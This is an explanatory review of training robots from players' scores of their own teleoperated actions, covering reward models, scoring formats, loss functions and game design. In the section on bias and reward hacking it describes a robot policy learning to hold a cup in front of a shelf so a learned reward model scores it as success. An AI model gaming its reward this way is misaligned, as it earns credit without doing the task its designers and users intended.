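# Training robots on players' scores of their own teleoperated actions: methods, human bias and reward hacking

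## How a player's score becomes a robot's behaviour

One way to teach a robot a physical task is to have people steer it through a game-like interface and score their own actions. Engineers fit a function to those scores, and the robot then practises until its behaviour scores as highly as it can on that function. The method combines two older ones, teleoperation and reinforcement learning. Teleoperation is direct control of a robot from a distance, using a joystick, mouse, headset or matching arm. In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error to repeat the actions that receive high scores.

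The player is the person steering the robot. An episode is one attempt at a task, which the system stores as a sequence of observations (camera images, joint positions) and actions (the player's commands). A score is a judgement of how good an action or an episode was, and a self-score is a score that players give their own actions. Scores serve as training data for the robot and are separate from the points a game awards, for instance on a leaderboard, to keep people playing.

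### Policies, rewards and discounting

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, the robot's rule for choosing an action from what it observes. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network that turns images and joint positions into motor commands many times a second. Training also needs a reward function, which assigns a number, the reward, to each action in each situation. As the robot attempts the task, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. The algorithm counts the total reward over the whole attempt, so the robot can learn a step that brings no immediate reward, such as backing off to get a better grip.

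Later rewards usually count for less. If r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, the robot maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot arm to push a memory card into its slot. The robot took ten steps a second and earned a reward of 1 for finishing, discounted by a factor of 0.97 per step. It finished in 4.8 seconds, compared with 8.3 for a policy that had learned by copying people. After discounting, the reward is worth about 0.23 at 4.8 seconds and about 0.08 at 8.3. The faster insertion therefore earns nearly three times as much, although the success reward itself does not depend on speed.

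### Why the reward is hard to write by hand

Suppose a gripper must put a cup on a shelf without knocking anything. A programmer might start with a reward of 1 when the cup is on the shelf and 0 otherwise. But according to *SERL* (2024), which describes a software package for robot learning, a robot that works from images typically needs a perception system to determine whether it has succeeded. "Without knocking anything" is harder to specify, because the programmer has to decide whether nudging a jar by a centimetre counts and how many seconds of delay are worth accepting to avoid a nudge. Most people could judge any particular video without being able to write down the rule. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) attributes the difficulty partly to users having only an implicit understanding of what they want.

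Hand-written rewards work for some behaviours. Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, give grasping objects and flying without crashing as examples, but argue that the approach scales badly as tasks get more complex. Hand-written terms also tend to remain in systems that learn the rest of their reward. Luo and colleagues used a learned success detector, but added a small hand-written penalty for grasping tasks to stop the robot from using its gripper needlessly.

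Leike and colleagues' alternative is reward modelling. People give feedback, from which a reward model (a learned reward function, usually a neural network) is trained. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy using the model's output as the reward. This separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it.

### One episode, from the player to the robot

In a hypothetical episode of the cup task, a player steers the robot for 18 seconds, watches the replay, and scores each stretch of it from 0 to 10.

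| Seconds | What the gripper did | Self-score |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Moved to the cup | 8 |
| 4–7 | Closed on the handle, slipped, closed again | 5 |
| 7–12 | Lifted the cup and carried it to the shelf | 9 |
| 12–14 | Swung wide and tipped over a jar | 1 |
| 14–18 | Set the cup down upright | 8 |

The player gives the whole episode a 3. The game might still award 50 points because the cup arrived. An independent success measure checks the outcome without using the player's score or the reward model. In this case, someone would look at the shelf afterwards, see the jar on its side and record a failure.

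Next, engineers fit the reward model. They show a network the recorded images, and perhaps the actions, and adjust it until its outputs match the scores across many episodes. The model can then score moments that no player has scored, which saves human effort. Cabi and colleagues had people annotate 894 episodes of a block-lifting task, and the resulting model could label about 37,900 stored episodes. In a simulated example from OpenAI's *learning from human preferences*, a person spent less than an hour judging clips while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of practice at a backflip.

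A single success label per episode can be enough to give the robot a reward at every step. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) derived these rewards from the label: minus 1 for each step, then 0 at the end if the attempt succeeded or a large penalty if it failed. They then trained a second network to predict the remaining reward. A sudden drop in that prediction marks where an attempt went wrong, so the player doesn't have to identify the mistake.

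The policy then trains on these numbers. Luo and colleagues let the robot practise on the real task, usually for one to two and a half hours. Cabi and colleagues trained their robot entirely from stored recordings. After training, the robot acts without a player at the controls.

### What scoring adds to copying

The obvious alternative to using scores is to train the robot to copy the player's actions. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes this method, called behavioural cloning, in which a network predicts the next action from the images and the robot's state, and training reduces the difference between its prediction and what the person did. Copying can work very well. In a bottle-and-box task in *Teleopit* (2026), operators of a humanoid robot succeeded in 96 of 100 attempts, and the team discarded the four failures. Two policies trained to copy the successful attempts succeeded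 in 18 of 20 and 19 of 20 trials. Scores add little when the operators are good and the task is short.

Players in a game will often be worse than that. Potter notes that the controls are clumsy, operators often cannot feel what the robot touches, and only a fraction of teleoperated data seems to end up useful. Keeping only the successful episodes does not fully solve this. Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues (2026) found in *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* that novices often complete the task with wasted motion and repeated corrections, or with the arm close to its joint limits. A robot that copies those episodes learns the same habits, since imitation can at best match its demonstrations, according to Amin and colleagues.

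Scores make failed attempts useful. Training by copying means either discarding the cup episode above or teaching the robot to tip over jars. A reward model can use all 18 seconds, and the two bad ones may be the most informative, since a model trained only on good behaviour has no examples of what should score low. Luo and colleagues collected five examples of an unfinished task for every finished one. Cabi and colleagues kept all their human demonstrations, though about 15% ended in failure. Their policies lifted a block in 80% of ordinary trials and stacked one in 60%; when they trained only on episodes from the task itself, success fell to zero in nearly every condition. This is good evidence for keeping a wide range of experience, but weaker evidence for the value of players' failures in particular, because much of the extra data came from other tasks and from random motion.

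A robot can also learn from bad episodes without a reward function. For *π0.7* (2026), a general-purpose robot model, people tagged episodes with a quality score from 1 to 5 and marked the mistakes. The model learned which actions go with which tags, and users then ask it for high quality and no mistakes. Reinforcement learning also searches for actions that no player demonstrated.

A robot trained by reinforcement learning may come to do better than the player. Across the tasks Luo and colleagues tested, reinforcement learning reached 100% success, against an average of 49.7% for imitation, and cut the average time from 9.6 seconds to 5.4. For most tasks, both methods received the same number of episodes and a comparable amount of human correction. Ten times as many demonstrations of flipping an object in a pan did not raise the imitation policy's success rate, which went from 47% to 46%.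 With the reward alone, and no demonstrations or corrections, the robot never succeeded on the three tasks where the team tried this. With demonstrations but no corrections, it succeeded 100% of the time on flipping, 48% on the memory card task and 0% on the car dashboard task.

All of this assumes, as Leike and colleagues state openly, that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. This is plausible for the cup, since a player who cannot avoid the jar can still see that it fell. But the assumption is about judging outcomes in general, whereas self-scoring requires players to judge their own work fairly. If the robot is to outdo the players, the reward model must also assign sensible rewards to behaviour that appears in none of their recordings.

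### Random error, bias and reward hacking

Random error is variation in scores that has no consistent cause. The same player might give the cup episode a 3 today and a 4 tomorrow. Over many scores, those that are too high and those that are too low balance out.

Bias shifts scores in one direction. If the camera angle hides the jar, every player will score seconds 12 to 14 too high, and a thousand more episodes will only reinforce the reward model's error. Players who score themselves leniently also introduce bias.

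Reward hacking is behaviour that earns high reward without doing what the designers wanted. For example, if the reward model gives high reward whenever the cup covers part of the shelf in the image, the robot may learn to hold the cup in front of the shelf and never let go. The robot can find this behaviour even if no player ever did it or scored it. *SERL* warns that a policy in training can discover states that a learned success detector wrongly classifies as successful.

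### Who gives the scores

Experiments on learning from scores use three kinds of scorer, and results from one do not automatically carry over to the others.

People who score their own actions know what they were trying to do, which an onlooker has to guess, and they have a stake in the score. In *ASHA* (2022), a study of assistive robot arms, the user steering the arm also signals whether the attempt succeeded. This feedback trains the interface that turns the user's input into movement, so the user stays in control throughout.

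More often, people score a robot or another person. For Cabi and colleagues, annotators watched recordings and drew a curve of progress over time, but nothing indicates that they were scoring their own runs. Amin and colleagues mostly labelled the robot's own attempts. In *USER* (2026), a system for training robots on real hardware, operators gave each attempt a 1 or a 0, and a reward model fitted to about 1,600 images then worked about as well as the human marks on a peg-insertion task. That is encouraging for the step from scores to reward model, but it is only one task, and one with a clear finish. When a scale has more than two grades, scorers can leave the middle almost unused. Operators in *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) had a middle grade for partly competent attempts and used it for 89 of 2,518 robot runs. This doesn't show whether players would use a middle grade as rarely when scoring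 themselves.

The remaining kind of scorer is a program. In a simulated task, researchers have access to the true reward, so they can generate scores from it and add errors of any size or pattern. This takes little effort and lets them compare what the scores imply with the true reward exactly. Such experiments can show how a given error affects a policy, but not whether people make that error. A simulated robot can still have a human scorer, as in OpenAI's backflip experiment.

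### Which links researchers have tested together

Most work on games does not go as far as training a reward model. *RoboCade* (2025) treats operators as players and episodes as attempts, and it produces demonstrations. In *RoboCrowd*, Mirchandani, Yuan and colleagues (2024) put a robot in a café with points and a leaderboard, and trained policies by imitation. Cornman and Wolff (2014) let people play Whack-A-Mole with a real robot through a web browser, and used the game's score to filter the demonstrations. The most recent system, described in *From Gameplay to Policy* (2026), uses no robot during play. People cook in virtual reality with their bare hands, and software annotates the gameplay. The paper describes gamification in robot policy learning as still scarce.

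MIT EECS's *New method uses crowdsourced feedback to help train robots* describes HuGE, a method that uses non-experts' feedback to suggest where a robot should explore. Its developers chose not to use that feedback as a reward, because the robot would try to match the reward too exactly.

Outside robotics, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined expert play in nine Atari games with preferences between clips, fitted a reward model and used it to train a policy. The policy beat imitation in seven of the games.

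| Work | Game for players | Source of scores | Reward model | What the data trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | No | Operators, on their own runs | Yes | Robot arms |
| Cabi and colleagues | No | Annotators | Yes | Robot arm |
| *ASHA* | No | The person steering | No | Control interface |
| Mirchandani and colleagues | Yes | Annotators | No | Robot arms, by copying |
| Cornman and Wolff | Yes | The game | No | Robot, by copying |
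| Ibarz and colleagues | Atari | Preferences between clips | Yes | Atari-playing policy |

No published system appears to run the whole chain, from a game through players' self-scores and a reward model to a trained robot. Luo and colleagues come nearest. Their operators marked success and failure in their own teleoperated runs, collecting about 200 positive and 1,000 negative examples in around five minutes. The resulting classifier was generally more than 95% accurate, and the robot learned from its output. *HACTS* (2025) used the same method with different controls to train a robot to close a rubbish bin. But the operators in the original study were researchers who had good reason to want accurate labels, and they were judging a clear outcome, whether a memory card was in its slot. A player who has just tipped over a jar and is choosing between a 1 and a 4 has a less clear-cut judgement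 to make, and a leaderboard on the screen may tempt them to score themselves too highly.

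## Designing the game: controls, tasks and points

A leaderboard may distort players' judgement, but the game's design affects the data before anyone scores an attempt. Designers choose the controls, camera views, tasks, time limits and what earns points, and these choices influence which movements players make. If hardly any players set a cup down slowly, the reward model has few slow placements to learn from, even if players score honestly.

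### Controls

Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, treat the input device as a filter between what a person means to do and what the system records:

(s, a) ~ φₓ(π_H(s), ρ)

Here s is the situation, a is the recorded action, π_H is the person's way of choosing actions, ρ is how the environment responds, and φₓ is the change that device x introduces. For instance, joysticks make it easy to move in straight lines, so joystick recordings tend to contain many of them.

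On a keyboard with one key per direction, a player who wants to move the cup up and to the left has to alternate between two keys, so the path becomes a staircase. Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *ROBOTURK*, warn that game interfaces often produce long, axis-aligned paths without the natural variation of a hand movement, because the user controls only some directions at once. They had eight students sort objects into bins with a simulated arm. The students took 151 seconds on average with a keyboard, 113 with a 3D mouse (a small joystick that also twists), 90 by moving a phone through the air and 79 with a virtual-reality controller. The test did not include gamepads. In *RISE* (2024), a paper on robot imitation from 3D images, handling a single cup took 46 seconds by keyboard and 17 with more natural controls. Although the keyboard episodes took longer, they contained fewer recorded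 steps, about 30 against 103.

Players may push a gamepad's analogue sticks as far as they will go, even though the sticks should allow slow and diagonal movement. A player who handles the cup like that will record no gentle approaches. In *RGame*, Lapping-Carr (2009) let people play football with Sony's Aibo robot dogs and noticed that they mostly pushed the sticks to the limit. Lapping-Carr put this down to impatience to see the robot respond. The project switched to Wii remotes, which steer by tilting, and new users could control the dogs within a minute or two. These were informal observations at demonstrations, with no measurements.

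The device also affects how well a robot learns. Li and colleagues had one person record 100 episodes of each of three tasks with each of three methods: guiding the arm by hand, a virtual-reality controller and a 3D mouse. Policies that copied the hand-guided episodes did best at opening a drawer and turning over a glass. They did worse at pressing a sanitiser pump, because the system had recorded where the arm went but not how hard it pushed. To measure consistency, the team compared each recorded action with the average action in the most similar arm positions. Hand-guiding gave more consistent actions on the first two tasks, while teleoperation covered a wider range of positions. Adding virtual-reality episodes to a small number of hand-guided ones raised success by 20% on average over either alone. The team trained only policies that copy, not a reward model, which might benefit more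 from the variety because it has to rate whatever situations the robot gets into.

Software can smooth clumsy recordings, but some of them then fail when replayed. *AXIS* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where more than 70,000 people have steered a simulated robot arm by keyboard, mouse, on-screen joystick or gamepad. The raw recordings contain jitter and stalls, so the software cuts out pauses, smooths the motion and resamples it at 20 steps a second. This reduced average jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) by 81%, but it also reduced the share of recordings that completed the task on replay from 100% to 86%. This would be a serious problem for self-scoring, because a player's score for a successful attempt could end up attached to a recording that fails. Cutting pauses also removes signs of hesitation, which might have helped to explain a low score. It seems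 safer to attach the scores to the raw recording.

### What the player sees

*Robot Learning through Crowd-Based Games* (Cornman and Wolff, 2014) describes a browser game in which players steered a real robot around a Whack-A-Mole table. The camera showed the table from a raised position at the side, because an overhead view would have made it hard to tell which moles were up, and the robot would have blocked a view from behind. Players clicked buttons laid over the video to choose among six actions: driving to one of three positions or hitting one of three moles within reach. Because the robot's software performed every movement, players didn't have to contend with clumsy controls, but the data contain nothing about how to move.

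A harder decision is whether players should see more than the robot does. Lapping-Carr wanted the robot to decide as its teacher would with the same information, so players were shown a display of what the robot perceived. *RoboCade* shows players a live 3D reconstruction of the table from a viewpoint that follows the gripper, with a virtual beam marking where the gripper is pointing, but its policies learn from ordinary camera images and the gripper's position.

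Extra help probably leads to better episodes, but it can make players' scores harder for the reward model to learn. Suppose the moving viewpoint shows the jar falling but the robot's own cameras miss it. The player correctly gives a 1, and the reward model has to learn to predict that 1 from images that show nothing wrong.

Players also see everything slightly late. Mandlekar and colleagues found that a simulated delay of 120 milliseconds each way made little difference to completion times. But over a real connection from California, two tasks took 24 and 28 seconds longer with a server in China than with one in Oregon. Cornman and Wolff suspected that lag discouraged players more than anything else.

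### Tasks, time limits and feedback

The designers of *RoboCade* began with three tasks they wanted a robot to learn and built an easier or more varied game around each.

| Task for the robot | Game version | What the game changes |
|---|---|---|
| Line up a USB adapter and a computer mouse on a desk | SceneTwins: arrange two animal blocks to match a picture laid over the table | A new goal in each round |
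| Pick up a bottle and show its barcode to a scanner | GroceryCheckout: scan the toy groceries on a receipt and put them in a basket | More objects, easier to grip |
| Put a roll of tape in a box and close the lid | AnimalDorms: return toy animals to boxes of the matching colour | More starting positions, no lid |

Making a task easier helps novices finish it more often, so the data contain more complete attempts, but it can also remove the part that the robot most needs to practise. Players of AnimalDorms, for example, never close the lid, which takes precise movement. Varying the goal keeps players interested and gives the robot a wider range of grasps and placements. Cornman and Wolff considered making the moles pop up faster as the game went on, as arcade versions do, but decided against it because it might interfere with what the robot had learned.

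*RoboCade* also gives each task a time limit that is meant to challenge non-experts and is shown as a bar that fills up. No experiment on these systems has measured whether such a bar makes players careless, but someone with four seconds left might easily skip a last correction. Time pressure may not be needed to train a fast robot, because discounting already rewards speed during reinforcement learning. Players could work at a comfortable pace and let the robot learn a quicker route. Time limits are also useful when many players share one robot. Cornman and Wolff fixed each game at two minutes largely so that they could predict the queue.

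The way recordings are prepared after play can also introduce a preference for speed. Zhao and colleagues' software ranks successful attempts with the shortest first, although by default it keeps all the eligible ones for training.

Feedback effects show players which actions count. *RoboCade* highlights the gripper when it is holding something. In GroceryCheckout, a successful scan sets off a beep, a tick on the receipt and a burst of confetti. These effects come before the item goes into the basket, so they don't depend on how it lands. A player guided by them will probably take more care scanning the item than placing it in the basket.

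### What *RoboCade* found

Players control *RoboCade*'s real robot arm over the internet with GELLO, a 3D-printed controller built like a small copy of the arm. When a player bends a joint of the controller, the same joint of the robot bends, which avoids the stepped paths that keyboard control produces. The system then trains policies to imitate the players' actions. Players do not score their attempts, and the system does not learn a reward.

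For each pair of tasks, the team collected 200 episodes of the game version and 80 ordinary episodes of the target task (150 for the box). They trained one policy on the target episodes alone and another on an equal mixture of both kinds, then gave each 25 trials. With the mixture, success rose from 12% to 28% on the desk task, by 16 percentage points on the box and by 56 on the bottle. The team also tried the bottle and box with π0.5, a large general-purpose robot model that starts out far more capable. The game data added 12 points on the bottle and nothing on the box when objects were in familiar places, but 48 on the bottle and 36 on the box when they were in unfamiliar places.

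The desk result is seven successes instead of three, which could easily be luck. The bottle result is much less likely to be luck, and the gains in unfamiliar places suggest that variety in the game tasks helps. But the mixed policies had 200 more episodes to learn from, and no comparison policy received 200 extra episodes collected without the game. The experiment therefore supports the choice of tasks but does not show whether points and confetti improved the episodes. The paper also gives no details of who recorded the game episodes, so they may not represent what novices would produce.

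A separate study used 18 novices, seven of them in a different US state from the robot. They performed the three game tasks with *RoboCade* and with a plain interface, using the same controller for both. They rated *RoboCade* 27% more intuitive, 24% more enjoyable and 24% more motivating, though the preference was only marginally significant for AnimalDorms, the shortest and easiest game. They completed 77.1% of tasks with *RoboCade* and 69.7% with the plain interface. The plain interface showed several ordinary camera views instead of the moving 3D one, so some of the improvement may come from the better view. Sessions lasted an hour at most, which is too short to tell whether people would keep playing once the novelty wore off.

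In *RoboCade*, players accumulate points as they play more episodes and games. The points unlock badges and determine players' ranks on a public leaderboard, so a player can climb it by playing a lot. The team acknowledges that quality control is difficult with novices and leaves to future work a points system that rewards good movements.

### Do points and leaderboards improve the data?

In the most direct test, by Cornman and Wolff, 191 people played 523 games of Whack-A-Mole over two weeks in 2014. The system randomly gave each account a high-score table, extra levels, both or neither. Compared with players who had neither, the share who played more than three games was about 4 percentage points higher with the table, 8 with the levels and 12 with both. Differences in the average number of games were too noisy to interpret. On the first level, which everyone could play, the group with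 neither feature scored significantly lower than the others, and the group with only the high-score table scored highest. Players with neither feature were also much more likely to give up within a minute, which earns few points, so the table may have kept people playing without making them more skilful.

The study also tested whether game scores can be used to pick out good training data, which is close to what a reward model has to do. The robot learned by copying moves in the data. It did better when trained on the top-scoring quarter than on the bottom quarter, but no better than when trained on all the data. With all the data, it averaged 16 points a game, compared with 12 for human players.

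The explanation is that the system stored an entry only when a player drove the robot or hit a mole, and had no action for waiting. Many low scorers had chosen sensible moves but paused for too long, suffered from lag or left early. None of this appeared in their data, so the robot copied the moves without the delays. Players' self-scores could have the same problem. If a player gives an attempt a low score for hesitating, and the cleaning software has cut out the hesitation, the low score is attached to a good movement.

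Some robots easily hold people's attention. At a 2007 conference, two children of about eight to ten played with an early version of *RGame* for half an hour, until the batteries ran out. In later versions, the robot could learn during play. A player could hand over control at any moment, watch what the robot had learned, then take back control and correct it. In informal tests, the researchers taught a robot dog to approach a ball and to score a goal.

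### A kitchen without a robot

*From Gameplay to Policy* describes Project Kitchen, a virtual-reality cooking game that avoids the problem of controls by giving players no robot to operate. Players unlock cuisines from different regions and follow a branching story while the headset records 26 joints of each hand 30 times a second.

A robot gripper cannot copy a human hand directly, so the project extracts from the recordings where the hand touches an object and how it then moves relative to that point. A network learns to predict both from a single image. The robot policy still learns by imitation, but it uses these predictions as hints.

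The team pre-trained this network on ten hours of play. In simulation, with five demonstrations of each task, the hints raised average success from about 65% to 75%. With 50 demonstrations, the gain shrank to 4 percentage points. On a real humanoid robot with ten demonstrations per task, successes rose from 30 to 41 out of 60. With an identical network that had not been pre-trained on the gameplay, the robot succeeded 28 times. That comparison is stronger than anything in *RoboCade* because it rules out the larger network as the explanation for the gain. It does not separate the effect of the game from that of virtual reality, since no one played a version of the cooking game without the unlocking and the story.

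Players' actions also varied more than the demonstrations in a standard simulation benchmark. In half of the benchmark's task groups, every demonstration approached the object in essentially the same way, while none of Project Kitchen's 11 groups showed so little variation. Ten study participants reported less arm fatigue and mental effort when playing the game than when teleoperating a robot.

The game automatically detects when a step is finished, using hand-written rules about positions, counts and volumes, such as whether enough liquid has reached the second container. It can do this because the game engine tracks where everything is. But the rules have the usual gaps of hand-written success conditions. If a rule checks only volume, a player who pours the soup wildly may pass as easily as one who pours it well.

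### Points are a reward function for the player

The points system acts as a reward function for the player and can go wrong in the same ways as a robot's. None of the papers on these systems reports players exploiting the points, so what follows is inferred from the incentives.

Suppose a player in the cup game earns 50 points when the cup reaches the shelf, plus 5 points for every second under 20. A careful player lowers the cup until it touches the shelf, opens the gripper and finishes in 18 seconds. A rougher player lets go a few centimetres above the shelf while the arm is still moving, and finishes in 12 seconds. Resetting the table takes 12 more seconds each time.

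| | Careful | Rough |
|---|---|---|
| Points per success | 60 | 90 |
| Attempts in ten minutes | 20 | 25 |
| Points in ten minutes, if none fail | 1,200 | 2,250 |

Some dropped cups will fall off the shelf and earn nothing. A rough player who fails on a fraction f of attempts earns 2,250 × (1 − f) points, so they can fail on up to about 47% of attempts and still lead the table with more than 1,200.

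The recordings then fill up with early releases, and a robot that copies the successful recordings learns to drop cups. A reward model can do better if players honestly give their drops a 3, but it still has few examples of the gentle placement that deserves a 9. Players may also be reluctant to give a drop a 3 when they have just seen it earn 90 points on the screen.

The obvious fix is to deduct points for damage. In Whack-A-Mole, players lost several times as many points for hitting a good mole as they earned for hitting an evil one. That rule was workable because the software always had a record of which mole was up. A cup game would need to detect a tipped jar or a hard landing, which brings back the problem of writing the reward by hand. If a designer could award points for everything that makes a placement good, there would be little need for players' scores.

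The game could remove most of the incentive to rush more simply, by dropping the speed bonus and ranking players on a fixed number of attempts instead of a running total. Over 20 attempts at 50 points each, the careful player would earn 1,000, and a rough player who loses one cup in five would earn 800. A cup that stays on the shelf would still earn the same points however hard it landed, so players would have to record that difference when they score their own actions.

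## Collecting scores and fitting a reward function

The scoring format partly determines whether a player's score can show that the cup landed too hard. With only two buttons, "success" and "failure", a player can't record that a success was rough.

| Format | What the player does | Most information per answer | Loss function that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | Presses one of two buttons after the attempt | 1 bit | Binary cross-entropy |
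| Number per episode | Gives the attempt 0 to 10 | 3.5 bits | Squared error |
| Rating class | Picks one of, say, five labels from "very bad" to "very good" | 2.3 bits | Ordinal or ranking loss |
| Slider per action | Gives each short movement 0 to 10 | 3.5 bits per movement | Squared error on each action |
| Reward sketch | Draws a curve of progress over the video | Hundreds of values a minute, most of them close to their neighbours | Ranking loss within the episode |
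| Choice between two clips | Picks the better clip | 1 bit | Bradley–Terry |
| Slider between two clips | Moves a slider towards the better clip | 4.4 bits with 21 positions | Gaussian model of the slider's position |

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The figures are upper limits. If 95 of 100 attempts succeed, marking each one as a success or failure gives only about 0.29 bits per attempt on average, because the answer is nearly always the same. Scores also give less information if players would answer differently on another day.

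A loss function measures how far the reward model's outputs are from the scores, and training adjusts the network to minimize this loss. Operators have given success marks to their own runs, but most evidence on the other scoring formats comes from scores given by programs or by people judging robots or simulated figures that acted autonomously.

### Marks and numbers

When players mark each attempt as a success or a failure, the reward model outputs a probability p that the attempt succeeded. The binary cross-entropy loss is −log p if the player marked a success and −log(1 − p) if they marked a failure. With p = 0.9, the loss is 0.11 for a success and 2.3 for a failure, so confident mistakes have the most influence on training.

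When the score is a number, the simplest loss is the squared error (R − s)², where R is the model's prediction and s is the score. If a player gives two identical placements a 3 and a 5, the loss is smallest when the model predicts 4, so random error averages out. Squared error also assumes that steps of equal size on the scale mean the same thing, but Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) point out in *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"* that the step from 5 to 7 may feel different from the step from 3 to 5.

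They also measured how consistently people rate the same clip. Ninety crowdworkers watched 200 three-second clips of a robot trying to press a button. Half of the workers marked each movement good or bad, and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. The last 100 clips repeated the first 100 without the workers knowing. The good-or-bad group repeated their earlier answer 76.3% of the time. The 0-to-10 group gave exactly the same score only 25.2% of the time, but came within two points of it 77.7% of the time.

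Numbers picked at random would fall within two points of each other only about 40% of the time, whereas random good-or-bad marks would match 50% of the time. The 40% assumes that people use all the numbers equally, which they don't in practice. The numbers therefore seem at least as repeatable as the marks when differences of up to two points are allowed. Giving numbers also took no more effort, since both groups needed a little under 30 minutes.

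On the second viewing, 48 of the 90 workers gave noticeably higher scores on average, and 16 stayed about level. Yu and colleagues then tried correcting the scores with a method called STEADY, which sorts them into likely positive and likely negative feedback and uses their size as a measure of confidence. On a robot reaching task, models trained on the corrected scores did better than those trained on raw scores or on good-or-bad marks.

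A score for a single action is ambiguous. A player who gives "moved to the cup" an 8 might mean that the movement was good in itself, that it put the robot in a good position, or that it was better than what the robot usually does. Different learning methods assume different meanings. If engineers treat the 8 as an ordinary reward, the robot may earn it repeatedly by backing away from the cup and approaching again. Yu and colleagues compared the scores with three such interpretations and found that numbers and good-or-bad marks did not differ significantly in how well they matched any of them.

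### Rating classes

Labels such as "bad", "fair" and "good" have an order, but nothing fixes the distance between them. White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, designed a loss for this kind of data. Their reward model predicts a total reward for each clip, and the software rescales these totals so that the lowest in the dataset is 0 and the highest is 1. Boundaries B₀, B₁, …, Bₙ divide that range into n classes. The probability that a person puts a clip with rescaled total R into class i is proportional to

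exp[−k(R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁)]

where k sets how sharply the classes separate. With five equal classes and k = 30, a clip at R = 0.5 has a 62% chance of landing in the middle class and a 19% chance for each class next to it. The loss is −log of the probability of the class that the person chose. That comes to 0.48 if they chose the middle class and 5.3 if they chose the top one, which tells the network to raise its prediction.

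The software sorts the clips by predicted total and sets the class boundaries for each rater so that each class holds as many clips as the rater assigned to it. If a lenient rater calls 70 of 100 clips "good", the 70 clips with the highest predicted totals fall in the "good" class.

In a study with 20 people, White and colleagues compared rating single clips with choosing between two. Each participant spent 30 minutes on each format, teaching a simulated figure to run, swim or do a backflip. Participants gave 14.03 ratings a minute, compared with 8.7 choices, and found rating less demanding. The policies trained on ratings were about as good as those trained on choices, or better. Participants could only rate a clip "good" or "bad", so the extra speed probably came from watching one clip instead of two. The speed difference may also depend on the interface, since contractors in an earlier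 experiment took 3 to 5 seconds to choose between clips of the same length.

The best number of classes to offer is less clear. One of the researchers tried two to eight on the running task and got better policies with three to seven than with two or eight. This result comes from a single expert rater, with three runs per setting. With simulated ratings, more classes helped on one task and hurt on another.

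This loss also pulls the predicted totals of all clips in a class towards the middle of that class. But *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that clips with the same rating can differ in quality, by an amount that depends on the rater's standards. A "good" placement that was nearly "very good" shouldn't have to get the same total as one that was barely "good".

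R4, which Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) introduced in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, avoids this by using only the order of the classes. At each training step, R4 takes one clip from each class, predicts their total rewards and ranks them from 0 upwards. The loss compares the ranks with the classes:

L = (1/n) Σ (rankᵢ − classᵢ)²

Suppose a player rates three placements fair (1), good (2) and bad (0). If the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, it has swapped the fair and bad ones, and the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. The right order gives a loss of 0, however far apart the totals are. Ordinary ranks change in jumps, so they don't indicate which way to adjust the network during training. R4 therefore uses "soft" ranks, which change smoothly with the totals.

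Kharyal and colleagues prove that, if the ratings contain no errors and the network can represent the person's true reward function, minimising this loss yields exactly the reward functions that order the rated clips correctly. With random error, the loss fits the average rating, so the order stays correct unless a worse clip gets a higher average rating than a better one. The guarantee covers only rated clips, so two reward functions that order all of those clips the same way can still give different rewards to a movement that no player has tried.

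In the human study, eight people rated clips of two simulated robots, an arm reaching for a target and a one-legged hopper. Each person chose how many classes to use, and they ended up with between 4 and 12. They could add a lower class if they met a worse clip, and skip clips they felt unsure about. The researchers trained separate reward models for each person, using 100 ratings per task. Policies trained with R4 earned more of the simulator's own reward, which the participants never saw, than policies trained with the loss that White and colleagues designed. They averaged 1,410 compared with 724 on the hopper, and −28 compared with −45 on the arm. Participants rated the workload at about 2 out of 7, though the first three did not fill in that questionnaire.

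This is good evidence that R4 copes with the different ways people use a scale. But seven of the eight participants had a background in computing or AI, all had instructions on what counted as good, and nobody was scoring their own play. Some participants also put only one clip in a class. Because R4 trains on a clip from every class at every step, it uses that clip every time, and a careless rating of it would do a lot of damage.

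Another option is to treat a rating as both a label and a number. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) combines a classification loss with a regression loss, using weights learned during training. In six test environments, this worked better than either loss alone or a fixed mixture of the two.

### Drawing a curve over the video

Annotators for Cabi and colleagues drew progress curves, called reward sketches, which capture far more detail from each episode. Each curve runs from 0 to 1, with a green band at the top for frames in which the robot has succeeded. One person can label hundreds of frames a minute this way.

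The annotators largely agreed about which moments in an episode were better than others, but they often disagreed about the overall height of the curve. The reward model therefore learns from the order of moments within an episode. If the curve is more than 0.2 higher at moment q than at moment t, the model should rate q at least 0.1 higher than t. The loss for that pair is

max(0, r(t) − r(q) + 0.1)

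where r is the model's output. For example, a player might draw 0.7 while the gripper carries the cup and 0.3 when it hits the jar. If the model outputs 0.50 and 0.45, it has the order right but the gap is too small, and the loss is 0.05.

An additional loss, with ten times the weight, trains the model to separate successes from other frames. Frames above 0.85 on the curve count as successes, and the model should rate them at 0.9 or more and all other frames at 0.7 or less. This loss does depend on the height of the curve, so an annotator who draws everything a little high can make near misses count as successes.

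Cabi and colleagues collected 1,201 sketches for stacking blocks and 585 for lifting a cloth. The robot then lifted the cloth in 74% of 50 trials. They also trained a robot to insert a USB key while a person kept adding sketches. It started from 100 sketched demonstrations and passed 80% success within eight hours, while the annotator drew about 65 more sketches. These results show that rough curves drawn by people can be enough to train a real robot.

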